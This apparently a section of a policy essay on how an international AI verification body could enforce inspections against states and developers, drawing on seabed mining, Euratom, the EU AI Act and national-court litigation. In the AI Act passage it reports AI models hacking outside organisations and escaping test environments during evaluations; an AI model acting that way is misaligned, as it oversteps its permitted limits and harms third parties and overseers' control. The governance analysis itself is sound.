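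A right of appeal therefore protects the accused state less than it might seem. The Council is not especially fast either, taking more than three years to vote on the MH17 claim. In 2024 ICAO's Legal Committee recommended revised dispute rules for the Council to consider. Rules can require the Council to give reasons and meet deadlines, but they cannot make its representatives independent of the governments that appoint them.

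An AI council would also have a problem if the body's own staff were the main witnesses. ICAO audits how well states oversee aviation safety, but the MH17 case did not depend on those audits. In the refused inspection, the council would have to judge a dispute involving its own organisation and decide whether to believe its own inspectors. State A could reasonably object to this even if every council member tried to be fair.

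National competition authorities often both investigate companies and decide whether those companies broke the law. Courts can usually review their decisions, and many authorities keep the investigators apart from the people who decide. An AI treaty could separate these roles too. The inspectors would report the refusal, a panel of independent lawyers and technical experts would decide whether State A had broken the treaty, and the council would choose the political response. State A would get a fairer hearing than an ICAO-style vote offers, and if the panel had to rule on access within 30 days, the inspectors might still get in soon enough to find something.

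The case of the withheld model is harder for both procedures. State B could accuse State A of failing to supervise Developer D, but D could not be a defendant at the International Court of Justice or before a council that hears only disputes between states. The court or the council could order State A to obtain the real model from D, but State A would need power under its own law to make D hand it over.

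## Can a treaty give the body power over private developers?

If Developer D supplies the wrong model, the body could normally complain only about State A, because D is not a party to the AI treaty. However, a treaty can create rights and duties for private people that courts apply directly, if the states that made it intended this. The predecessor of the International Court of Justice accepted this in 1928, in a case about railway staff in Danzig.

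Few treaties give an international body direct power over companies. The law of the sea convention does so for seabed mining, and the Euratom treaty for Europe's nuclear industry. The EU's AI Act, which is legislation rather than a treaty, gives the European Commission similar powers over AI developers.

### When does a company's refusal become the state's breach?

A state is responsible for what its own officials do. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, it is also responsible for what a company does when exercising governmental powers or acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that the state later adopts as its own. Owning the company is not enough to make the state responsible. The deception of the evaluators was State A's act if a ministry told D which model to hand over, but not if D's managers came up with the plan alone.

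State A may still have broken a duty of its own. In November 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice found in 1980 that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy by doing nothing. The attack itself was not at first Iran's act, because nobody had shown that the militants were acting for the state. The occupation became Iran's act once its leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it.

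D's refusal could develop in the same way. If D turned evaluators away, that would at first be D's act. State A would break the treaty if it had promised to secure access and did nothing. If a minister then announced that D was right and must keep the evaluators out, the refusal would become State A's act as well.

How much State A has to do depends on what it promised. The most useful guidance is a 2011 advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). States that sponsor seabed miners must "ensure" that the miners follow the rules. The judges read this as a duty to make proper efforts, by passing and enforcing suitable laws, not as a duty to guarantee that miners comply. They added that the care required rises with the risk of the activity and can change as knowledge improves. By analogy, State A would need stricter controls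 on a developer of the most capable models than on one that makes spelling checkers.

The 2011 opinion also acknowledged that victims may get nothing if a sponsoring state has taken proper care and the company cannot pay for the damage. In the withheld-model case, the equivalent loss would be information. If State A passed a strict law and audited D every year but was fooled as thoroughly as the evaluators, the body would have no claim against State A and would still not have the real model. Drafters can avoid this gap by making State A guarantee the result, which many governments would refuse to do, or by giving the body rights against D.

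### Seabed mining: a contract with the company

The law of the sea convention puts the International Seabed Authority, an international organisation, in charge of the seabed outside national jurisdiction. A company may explore there only with a member state's sponsorship and a contract with the Authority. Under that contract, the company owes its duties directly to the Authority.

Article 153 of the convention lets the Authority inspect contractors' installations in the Area. If someone breaks the rules, Article 162 lets the Authority's 36-state Council start proceedings in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Article 187 lets the Chamber hear disputes between the Authority and either a member state or a contractor. The Authority does not need fresh consent from either, because states accept the Chamber's jurisdiction when they join the convention and companies accept it when they sign their contracts.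 Member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would a judgment of their own highest court.

Under Annex III, the Authority can fine a contractor in proportion to the violation. It can suspend or end a contract only if the contractor has ignored warnings and committed serious, persistent and wilful violations of the contract's fundamental terms, or has disobeyed a final binding decision. Except in an environmental emergency, the Authority must give the contractor a reasonable chance to go to court before it enforces any penalty.

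The convention came into force in 1994, but the Chamber received its first contentious cases only in June 2026. Two contractors brought them against the Authority.

The dispute began with the United States, which has never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make seabed mining easier under American law, including in international waters, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, owns two of the Authority's contractors: Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), sponsored by Nauru, and Tonga Offshore Mining, sponsored by Tonga. Its American subsidiary applied for US permits for many of the areas covered by those companies' contracts, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).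 The subsidiary had no contract with the Authority, so the Authority had to investigate the two companies that did.

The Council ordered an inquiry on 21 July 2025. According to ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Authority's Secretary-General asked all 21 contractors for information in January 2026. All replied, and none reported anything that put it at risk of breaking its contract. NORI added that the Secretary-General had no power to supervise contractors actively. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts, then picked out two contractors for closer attention.

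On 16 March the experts asked NORI whether it had "directly or indirectly" done anything that might help someone appropriate the seabed outside the convention, whether it had acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights, and whether it had shared exploration data with outsiders. NORI asked what procedure the experts were using and on what legal basis. Their chair replied that she could not take a position until the group had met. The group was not due to meet until 29 June, after NORI's 31 May deadline for answering. NORI filed its case on 5 June.

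Six weeks later, on 18 July, the Chamber granted both contractors temporary protection. The judges found that NORI had a plausible right to know the case against it, to respond, and to have an impartial procedure. They also found that a company excluded from a decision usually cannot regain the chance to take part, and that money may not make up for the loss. Hong (2026) points out in *Before Exploitation Begins* that the judges did not suspend the inquiry. According to The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), the judges ordered the Authority to follow due process and to give the contractors enough information and time to answer properly.

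Two days after the order, the Council considered NORI's application to extend its contract, which was due to expire on 22 July. Many members stressed that the inquiry was a separate procedure, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), and NORI received a five-year extension. When Hong wrote on 21 August, the Authority had found no breach and had said it would continue with its mandate. The July order does not decide whether the Authority treated the contractors unlawfully.

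By the end of September, the responsible US agency had certified an exploration application from The Metals Company's American subsidiary, and conservation groups had sued to challenge the decision, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Authority's members have discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on activities outside the convention, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Such an opinion would clarify the duties of states that joined the convention, but the United States has not joined it.

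As this case shows, a contract also gives the company a right to sue, and Developer D might well go to court before the AI body did. On 29 June the Chamber's president asked both sides not to do anything that might undermine the coming order. On legal advice, the Authority's experts immediately stopped considering NORI's extension and its request for clarification. They resumed work on the extension about a week later. A week's delay matters little for a mining contract that has run for 15 years, but an AI developer could delete many training records in that time. An AI treaty should therefore let the body keep preserving evidence while a court hears the company's complaint.

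The body could also avoid some complaints by publishing its procedure before it suspects anyone. The judges relied heavily on the Authority's own documents, including a warning in one report about an "inherent conflict of interest" when the same organ approves contracts and polices them. The same conflict would arise if an AI body both certified models and investigated false submissions.

An AI contract should also bind every company in the group that trains or runs the models. Otherwise, D could sign through a subsidiary that runs a chatbot while the parent company trains the powerful model under another name. NORI's contract extends to its employees, subcontractors, agents and others working on its exploration, but it is much less clear that this covers a sister company with its own permit from another government.

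### Euratom: a court order within three days

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, was founded by treaty in 1957 and shares its institutions with the EU. The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires nuclear operators to declare the basic technical features of their installations to the European Commission and to keep records of their materials. The Commission's inspectors have a right of access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need for their checks.

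If anyone opposes an inspection, Article 81 requires the Commission to ask the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union for an order to enforce it. The President must decide within three days. If that would take too long, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get access. By contrast, an AI body using the IAEA's standard arbitration terms could wait three months just for a full tribunal to be formed.

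Article 83 lets the Commission punish companies that break the safeguards rules. It can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away nuclear material.

The Commission used the third of these sanctions in 1990, against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company with about 200 employees in Lingen, Germany. On 8 May, staff took one of four boxes of uranium off a pallet, then left the pallet near some empty containers and forgot about it. The three remaining boxes held about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium material. Three days later, another employee was loading 72 empty containers for shipment to the company's American parent. He assumed that the boxes on the pallet were empty too, replaced their radioactivity labels with ones marking them as empty, and loaded them onto an ordinary lorry.

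The uranium went by road to Luxembourg and by air to Seattle. It reached the parent's plant in Richland, Washington, on 15 May, where a routine radiation check detected it. The German company had not noticed that anything was missing. It informed the Commission the next day. The seals showed that nobody had removed any material on the way.

After a hearing in Brussels in July, the Commission decided that the company had failed to give notice of an export and had broken two sets of record-keeping rules. The Commission accepted that nobody had acted deliberately, but considered the negligence too serious for a warning (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990*, 1990). It placed the company under administration for four months, for safeguards matters only. The administrators could see every document, enter every office and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and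 staff. The treaty required Germany to agree to the choice of administrators, and Germany did so on 15 August (European Commission, 1990).

The administrators started work on 21 August. In October the company asked the Court of Justice to annul the sanction. Under Article 83, such a challenge suspends a sanction unless the Court orders otherwise, so in November the Commission asked for immediate enforcement. The company replied that it did not object to the administrators finishing their work. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) granted the request on 7 December, two weeks before the administration was due to end.

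In its final judgment of 21 January 1993, the court rejected three arguments from the company, according to a summary by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. The company first argued that a simple mistake was not a serious violation. The judges held that the rules were meant to let the Commission know how much material was on site, and the faulty records had prevented this. The company also argued that the violation had ended before the Commission acted, but the judges found nothing in Article 83 that limited sanctions to continuing violations. Finally, the company called the sanction disproportionate because the Commission could have sent inspectors and the company had already improved its procedures. The judges answered that inspectors could only check the accounts, whereas administrators could impose changes against the management's will.

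Advanced Nuclear Fuels reported its own mistake, agreed on the facts and let the administrators carry on. The case shows that an international institution can take over part of a private company's management, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a company resisted. A hostile company could have sued on the first day and kept the sanction suspended for much of its four months. A developer could probably do a lot of damage in that time. Drafters of an AI treaty who copy Article 83 should reverse the rule on suspension, so that the sanction applies unless a judge stops it.

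The Euratom rules also cover something close to D's false submission. In 2021 the Commission found that a Portuguese nuclear research centre had broken them by failing to provide a correct and complete technical declaration on time (European Commission, 2021). The Commission did not need to show that any nuclear material was missing. If an AI treaty made accurate declarations a separate duty, the body would not have to prove that D's hidden model was dangerous to find a breach.

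Like most inspection systems, Euratom has a defence exception. Its safeguards do not cover material that an operator is specially processing for defence, or that a state has placed in a military establishment after that processing. A similar rule in an AI treaty would give D an incentive to find a military customer for its best model. The treaty's exception should apply to identified military work, not to every model that an army also uses.

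### The EU AI Act: conditions for selling in a market

The AI Act gives the European Commission power over companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The Commission's enforcement powers over these companies took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Commission can demand documents and information from a company. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole market, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.

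A company that refuses access or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If D had turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. The company can challenge the decision in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Unlike under Article 83 of the Euratom treaty, a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

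The first test may come soon. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that Claude had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

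Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that in early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

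The companies' best defence may be that the models were still in testing. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

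The Act's text makes the official's view harder to defend, though the view makes practical sense because Hugging Face suffered the same harm whether or not the model was for sale. The exemption depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market, and a hack does not obviously do that. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale when it was tested, or if the company's failures also affected models it sold in the EU.

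Such an exemption would be a bigger problem for a verification body, because a developer might use its most capable model only inside the company, perhaps for AI research. An AI treaty should apply once training reaches a set size or a model reaches a set capability, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model. Like Euratom, the AI Act excludes military uses, and it also excludes national security.

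### Where the power over companies comes from

| | Seabed mining | Euratom | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why must the company comply? | It signed a contract to get exclusive rights | It handles nuclear material in a member state | It places a model on the EU market |
| What can the institution do? | Fine it, or suspend or end the contract | Get an inspection order, install administrators, remove material | Demand access, fine it, restrict or withdraw the model |
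| Which court has jurisdiction? | Seabed Disputes Chamber | Court of Justice of the European Union | EU courts |

In all three regimes, either the institution controls access to something the company wants, or states have promised to use their own authorities to support the institution. The Seabed Authority, for example, can offer exclusive rights to part of the ocean floor. An AI body would have nothing similar to offer by default, since developers do not need its permission to buy chips or hire engineers. Its members would have to create an equivalent, for instance by agreeing that only developers under contract with the body may buy large numbers of advanced chips.

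Contracts work less well when another government offers the same thing without conditions. The Metals Company turned to American permits because the United States is not a party to the convention. If an AI treaty made chip purchases depend on a contract with the body, a country outside the treaty with its own chip supply could invite developers to move there. This would be harder to guard against in AI than in seabed mining, because a mining ship has to return to a particular part of the Pacific, while a developer can train its next model almost anywhere with enough electricity.

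Territorial power like Euratom's is better for getting inspectors into a site, since national authorities can force entry, but it depends on the state where the data centre is. Power based on market access reaches further, because the EU can fine an American developer without the US government's agreement, as long as the developer sells in Europe. However, a developer could pay the fine, or withdraw from a small market rather than reveal its best model. Withdrawing would be much less attractive if the market were the whole EU, or thirty countries acting together.

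A court with compulsory jurisdiction lets the body act without asking for the developer's consent each time, and gives the developer a way to challenge a biased or careless decision. Developers are more likely to hand over valuable secrets if they know a judge can punish misuse. Governments may also find it easier to grant strong powers to a body that answers to a court.

An international AI body need not hold all these powers itself. The IAEA has a safeguards agreement with Euratom and the Euratom member states that do not have nuclear weapons, and the Euratom treaty requires the Commission to satisfy itself that operators comply with obligations under such agreements. The Commission's direct powers therefore support commitments that states have made to the IAEA. An AI body could make a similar agreement with the EU or a national regulator, which would demand the model from the developer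 and share the results with the body. The body would then depend on the regulator's priorities, and confidentiality rules might prevent the regulator from passing on everything it learned.

### The withheld model

If an employee of D tells the body that the evaluators received the wrong model, the body's options then depend on which system the treaty has copied.

Under a seabed-style contract, D's false records would break a promise it had made directly to the body. The body could demand the real model, start proceedings in the treaty's tribunal and eventually fine D or end its contract. The contract should define the model precisely, perhaps by a digital fingerprint of its weights, and require D to report any more capable version. Otherwise D could argue that it had submitted a real model and that nobody had asked for the other one. The body would also have to tell D enough about the case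 for it to respond, while protecting the employee's identity. It could do both by relying on records that an inspection had confirmed instead of quoting the employee.

The main advantage of Euratom's rules is speed. The body could get an order within three days, and State A's police would have to help inspectors copy D's training records before anyone altered them. If D kept obstructing the tests, outside administrators could instruct its engineers to hand over the model. The administrators would need enough technical skill to recognise it. D's managers would know the company's systems far better than they did, so the body would be wise to include engineers who have worked for AI developers on the team.

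Under rules like the AI Act's, D could be fined for giving misleading information even if the hidden model were harmless. D's location would not matter if it sold in the members' markets. However, the body would need an answer to the research exemption if D had never sold the stronger model, because D could say that it gave the evaluators the model customers use and kept the other for its own research.

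The most workable treaty would probably require each member to pass a law that makes developers on its territory give the body accurate information and access, and makes its police carry out urgent orders. Developers that wanted to sell in any member's market would also have to sign a contract with the body and accept its tribunal. The contract would cover a foreign developer that State A could not control, and the law would still bind D if it ended its contract but stayed in State A.

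D might still face conflicting orders. If State A told D to withhold its model, as the Trump administration reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic, D could obey the body and break State A's law, or obey State A and lose access to other markets. State A's own law would not excuse it from its treaty obligations, but D would have a much more sympathetic case. The contract should require D to tell the body of any such order immediately, and should suspend the penalties against D while the body takes up the matter with State A. The contract should not excuse false records, because D could have told the evaluators that it was not allowed to show them the model.

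## Could the body sue a developer in a national court?

If the AI treaty has no tribunal that can hear claims against companies, the body could try to sue Developer D in a national court. Such a court can order a company to disclose its records, and local officials will enforce the order. But the court must recognise the body as a legal person and have jurisdiction over D, and the country's law must give the body a claim. Even then, D might plead immunity or keep its assets in a country that will not enforce the judgment.

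According to Reinisch's *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (2025), international organisations rarely sue private parties, although courts have usually allowed such suits.

### Can the body sue at all?

A standard clause in the *1947 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies* (as published by the Centre for International Law) gives each UN specialised agency the capacity to make contracts, own property and "institute legal proceedings". The convention binds a state only for the agencies that the state has named, so an AI body that became a specialised agency would still need State A to name it. A body outside the UN system could copy the clause into its own founding treaty.

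Courts have applied clauses like this without much difficulty. In 1950 a US court let the UN sue over cargo that was lost or damaged on an American-owned ship. Two years later the UN sued a company in Canada for money it was owed. The court rejected the company's argument that the Secretary-General had no authority under Canadian corporate law to represent the UN.

In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 lets organisations sue "to the extent consistent with the instrument creating them", as reproduced by Counsel Stack. But the Act covers only organisations that the president has designated by executive order, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's decision in *OSS Nokalva, Inc. v. European Space Agency* (2009). If the United States stayed out of the AI treaty, the president would probably not designate the body.

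The Arab Monetary Fund had a similar problem in England when it sued its former director-general, Jawad Hashim, to recover money it said he had embezzled. Britain was not a party to the Fund's treaty, and a treaty between foreign states does not create a legal person under English law. In 1991 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let the Fund sue because the United Arab Emirates, where it had its headquarters, had given it legal personality by federal decree. English courts recognise corporate bodies created under the law of a foreign state that Britain recognises, and the Lords treated the Fund as one of them. Lord Lowry disagreed because he thought the decree had only recognised an international organisation that already existed. In 1995 a bankruptcy court in Arizona also let the Fund take part in proceedings there, although the president had never designated it under the 1945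 Act.

An AI body could therefore sue in a country that never joined its treaty, provided its host state had made it a legal person under its domestic law. The host should pass that law before the body starts work, because D's lawyers would look for a gap.

### What would D have done wrong under national law?

A treaty that requires developers to be honest with evaluators may not give the body a claim it can bring in a national court. When the International Tin Council failed to pay its debts in the 1980s, its creditors sued the member states in England. The House of Lords (1989) held that British courts cannot enforce treaty rights unless Parliament has made them part of national law. Some other countries apply certain treaties directly, but the body would be safer with a claim under ordinary national law.

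Breach of contract would usually be the simplest claim. If D had promised to submit its most capable model, the body would only have to prove that D submitted a different one. It would not matter whether D's managers meant to deceive the body or an engineer uploaded the wrong file. The body could claim the cost of repeating the tests and ask the court to order D to hand over the promised model. English and American courts normally award money instead, but they can order performance when money would be inadequate. The body would have a good argument that money is inadequate here, because no other model can substitute for the one D withheld.

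The contract could also set in advance the sum a developer must pay for a missed evaluation, since the value of that evaluation is hard to prove. English courts enforce such a clause unless the sum is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in performance. An interest in finding out whether a model is dangerous should support a large sum, but no court has considered that kind of interest.

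A claim for misrepresentation does not require a contract. The body would have to show that D made a false statement, that the evaluators relied on it and that the body lost money as a result. For fraud, it would also have to show that D knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The false training records would help show this, because fabricating records is usually deliberate. But damages would compensate the body only for having been misled, so it might recover the $2 million it spent testing the wrong model and still have no right to test the real one.

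A statute could fill that gap by giving the body a right to accurate records and to the model itself. Its drafters would have to be careful about how far the right extends. The European Community, the EU's forerunner, learned this when it and 26 of its member states sued the tobacco company RJR Nabisco in the United States. According to the American Society of International Law, they alleged that the company had taken part in a worldwide money-laundering scheme in which traffickers smuggled drugs into Europe and the proceeds paid for the company's cigarettes.

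The European Community relied on the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which lets people whose business or property has suffered from racketeering sue for three times their losses. In 2016 the US Supreme Court held that RICO can apply to crimes committed abroad. But it also held, by 4 votes to 3, that a private plaintiff must prove an injury inside the United States (SCOTUSblog, *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. The European Community*, 2016). The Court treated the Community as a private plaintiff, even though it was a public body suing alongside governments. The Community had already given up its claims for losses in the United States, so the ruling ended the case, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

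The same thing could happen to an AI body. Suppose D is American and sends its false records to evaluators in Geneva. If the body sued under a US statute that required a domestic injury, D would argue that the injury was foreign because the body had wasted its money in Switzerland. A statute meant to help the body should name it as a possible claimant, cover deception wherever the evaluators work, and let the body sue without proving a financial loss.

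In the RJR case, the US government had argued for the limit on private claims, partly because they risked friction with other countries. Justice Stephen Breyer was unconvinced because the government had offered no examples and had not consulted any foreign governments. *Opinion analysis* (Howe, 2016) points out that the ruling left the US government free to bring its own RICO cases over foreign conduct. A legislature might likewise prefer to let its own prosecutors pursue D and give the body no right to sue.

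### Which country's courts?

The courts of State A would almost certainly have power over D, because D has its headquarters there. Courts elsewhere need some other connection. In the United States, a company can generally be sued over any matter only where it is "at home", usually where it is incorporated or has its main office. Elsewhere in the country, the dispute itself must be connected with the place where the court sits. EU courts can also hear some claims over wrongs that caused harm in their territory, so a body with a laboratory in France might be able to sue there if D had deceived the evaluators in that laboratory.

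A contract can avoid most of this argument by naming a court in advance. State A's courts are the obvious choice because D's records, managers and money are there, but they may be a poor one if State A's government sides with D. The government could ask the judge to exclude evidence on national security grounds, and in some countries losing that evidence can end the case. The contract could let the body choose between State A's courts and those of a neutral country where D also has offices.

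English courts can also order a search of a defendant's premises without warning, if there is a real risk that the defendant will destroy evidence. The claimant's lawyers may then enter with a supervising solicitor and copy files. They cannot force their way in, but a company that turns them away risks punishment for contempt of court. Such an order might be more useful to the body than the final judgment.

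### Can D plead immunity?

A private company has no immunity. But if State A owns D, D might claim the immunity that states have in foreign courts. British law gives a state-owned company that is legally separate from the state immunity only for acts in the exercise of sovereign authority. US law treats a company as part of a foreign state if the state directly owns most of its shares, but makes an exception to immunity for commercial activities.

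Immunity would therefore depend largely on what D was doing with the model. Selling a chatbot is commercial, even if a state owns the seller. If D trained the hidden model for State A's army and withheld it on a minister's orders, a foreign judge might well decide that the case concerned an act of government. The body's contract with a state-owned developer should include an express waiver of immunity. The waiver should cover enforcement as well as the lawsuit, because courts often require separate consent to the seizure of state property.

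### Could D sue back?

The body would normally have immunity too. Under the 1947 convention, UN agencies are immune from "every form of legal process" unless they expressly waive immunity in a particular case. US law may give less protection, because the Supreme Court has ruled that under the 1945 Act organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Immunity of International Organizations* explains that an organisation can therefore face claims over its commercial activities unless its founding treaty gives it more immunity.

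The body could lose some of that protection by suing D. Under a rule the International Law Commission (1983) drafted for states, a state that brings a case in a foreign court cannot claim immunity from a counterclaim based on the same facts or legal relationship. A judge could apply this rule to an international organisation by analogy. The body would reply that the 1947 convention, or a treaty modelled on it, requires an express waiver and that filing a lawsuit is not one. Courts have generally been reluctant to imply waivers, but Reinisch lists exceptions in which English, French and Nigerian courts treated a contract clause choosing their courts as a waiver.

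A counterclaim could be much larger than the original claim. Suppose the body sues D in the United States for the $2 million it spent on the test, and D counterclaims for $300 million, alleging that an evaluator leaked its training methods. The 1945 Act may extend the US immunity rules for foreign states to the body. Under those rules, D's counterclaim would not be capped at $2 million, because it concerns the same evaluation as the body's claim. The cap applies only to counterclaims that are unconnected to the case and fall under no other exception to immunity.

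Even if D won, it might be unable to collect. Under the 1947 convention, no waiver of immunity extends to "any measure of execution", so D could not seize an agency's bank account. But a court might require the body to deposit money for D's legal costs before letting the case go ahead. The body would also find it hard to recruit other developers if it ignored a judgment that it had leaked trade secrets.

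### Is this immunity fair to developers?

Part Three of the International Law Commission's draft guidelines covers disputes between international organisations and private parties. The Commission adopted the full set on first reading, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026).

The text is meant to protect both international organisations and the private parties in dispute with them. Guideline 9 says that immunity "is to be respected", so that organisations can work independently and effectively. Fife reports that the drafters chose this wording as a compromise because they could not agree on "should" or "shall". Guideline 10 calls on organisations that have immunity to try to settle their disputes with private parties, and says that they "shall make provision" for appropriate ways to settle them.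 Under guideline 11, courts or reasonable alternatives, such as arbitration and administrative tribunals, should become more widely accessible. These alternatives must be effective and must not amount to a denial of justice. Guideline 12 requires anyone who decides a case to follow fair procedures.

Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, had criticised an earlier draft a month before in *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal on the Third Report* (2026). He objected that immunity keeps private parties out of national courts but does not stop organisations from suing in them. He also thought that a free choice between methods of settlement means little when one side is much stronger, and that arbitration costs too much for most employment disputes and small commercial claims. He wanted firmer wording in favour of immunity, but complained that the draft did not say plainly that private parties'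 right of access to justice must also be respected.

The final text addresses some of these objections. Guideline 8 now says the parties should take account of any "disparity between them", which the drafters meant to include cases where the private party is the stronger one. An AI developer could easily be the stronger party if it has more lawyers than the body has staff. Even so, a rich developer has a legitimate complaint if the body can sue it for lying but cannot be sued for losing the developer's model weights.

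The 1947 convention requires UN agencies to provide a way to settle private disputes. An AI body should do the same by offering binding arbitration for developers' claims about leaks, damage and false reports. This would make it easier to justify keeping the body's immunity in national courts, and would give developers one less reason to refuse inspections.

### Would another country enforce the judgment?

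If D keeps its money abroad, the body may have to enforce its judgment in a second country. This can fail, as it did in a European case in the 1970s. Eurocontrol, an international organisation for air traffic safety, charges airlines for air navigation services. A German airline, LTU, did not pay, so Eurocontrol obtained a judgment in Belgium and asked the German courts to enforce it. A 1968 European convention required them to enforce judgments in "civil and commercial matters".

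*Opinion of Mr Reischl* (Reischl, 1976) explained that the appeal court in Düsseldorf had asked the European Court of Justice whose law decided what that phrase meant. The European Court of Justice held in *LTU Lufttransportunternehmen GmbH & Co. KG v Eurocontrol* (1976) that the phrase had its own European meaning, independent of either country's law, and did not cover a judgment in a dispute where a public authority had acted in the exercise of its powers. The airline had to use Eurocontrol's services, and Eurocontrol set the charges without negotiating them.

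The convention's modern replacement uses the same phrase. According to Conflict of Laws, the Court relied on the distinction again in 2007 when it excluded a compensation claim over wartime acts by armed forces. Courts in England and other common-law countries have a similar rule, discussed in The Commonwealth, against enforcing foreign public laws. In 1955, for example, the House of Lords refused to let India collect unpaid tax from a company being wound up in England.

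The type of claim the body brings therefore matters as much as the claim's strength. A fine that the body imposed on D under its treaty powers would closely resemble Eurocontrol's charges. Damages for breach of a contract D had negotiated would be more like an ordinary commercial debt, though D would argue that the contract was compulsory in practice if D could not buy chips without signing it.

European states dealt with the problem of the air charges by treaty. *Accord multilatéral relatif aux redevances de route* (1981), to which Eurocontrol is itself a party, requires members to recognise and enforce each other's final decisions on unpaid route charges. AI treaty members could agree to do the same for judgments against developers. The body could also put an arbitration clause in its contracts, because the 1958 New York Convention requires its more than 170 member states to enforce foreign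 arbitration awards. Some of them apply it only to commercial disputes, so D could again use the Eurocontrol argument that the dispute is not commercial, but the contract could state that both sides regard their relationship as commercial.

### Leaving it to the national authorities

The body may do better to leave court action to State A, which can make it an offence to obstruct or deceive international inspectors. State A's own officials can then go to court. They need no immunity and no special clause to sue, and the court already has power over D. Under Euratom, national authorities likewise carry out the access orders that the Commission obtains.

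The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass criminal laws that apply its prohibitions to people and companies. The United States did so in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which also covers inspections of private sites. The inspection rules had to comply with the US Constitution, which generally protects business premises from searches without a warrant.

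Under the Act, the government first asks the owner or operator for consent, which they may refuse for any reason. If they refuse, the government must get a warrant, and it normally applies without the company present. For a routine inspection, it needs only an administrative warrant. It does not have to suspect a violation, but it must explain to the judge why the site is subject to inspection and how it was selected. For a challenge inspection, which another member state requests because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

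The Act makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse entry or to disrupt, delay or impede an inspection it authorises. Since owners may withhold consent, a refusal presumably becomes an offence only once there is a warrant. Congress set the civil penalty at up to $25,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A person who knowingly obstructs an inspection can also go to prison for up to a year.

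These penalties would need to be much higher for AI. At the original rate, a 30-day refusal would cost at most $750,000, which a leading developer might willingly pay to hide a model worth billions. The threat of prison is probably a better deterrent, because the company cannot serve an executive's sentence.

The two kinds of warrant would also matter in the withheld-model case. If the body had the right to make routine checks of D's training records, State A's officials could get an administrative warrant without revealing that an employee had talked. If they had to show probable cause, they would have to give the judge some of the employee's evidence. Canada's Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in 2016, after World Bank investigators gave Canadian police information about suspected bribery. The defendants demanded more of the bank's files, but the court held that the bank had not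 given up the protection of its archives by sharing some documents voluntarily. A body with similar protection could help the police and still keep its other sources secret.

State A should also require D to file its training records with a national authority, which would pass them to the body. In the United States it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement on a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, and the maximum sentence is five years in most cases. If D sent false records only to the body, prosecutors might have to argue that this law applied.

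The 1998 Act also made the US government liable for certain wrongs by international inspectors as well as by its own officials. A company whose secrets an inspector leaks can therefore sue the government without having to overcome the inspector's immunity. State A could offer D the same protection, which would weaken D's excuse for keeping evaluators away from its real model.

The main weakness of this approach is that State A decides whether to use it. The 1998 Act lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it does not let the international inspectors seek a warrant themselves. If State A's prosecutors ignored the body's complaint about D, the body could not bring the criminal case itself. An AI treaty could at least require State A either to apply for a warrant within, for example, 48 hours of a refused inspection or to give the body written reasons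 for not applying.

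## What can the body do without a court when inspectors are refused?

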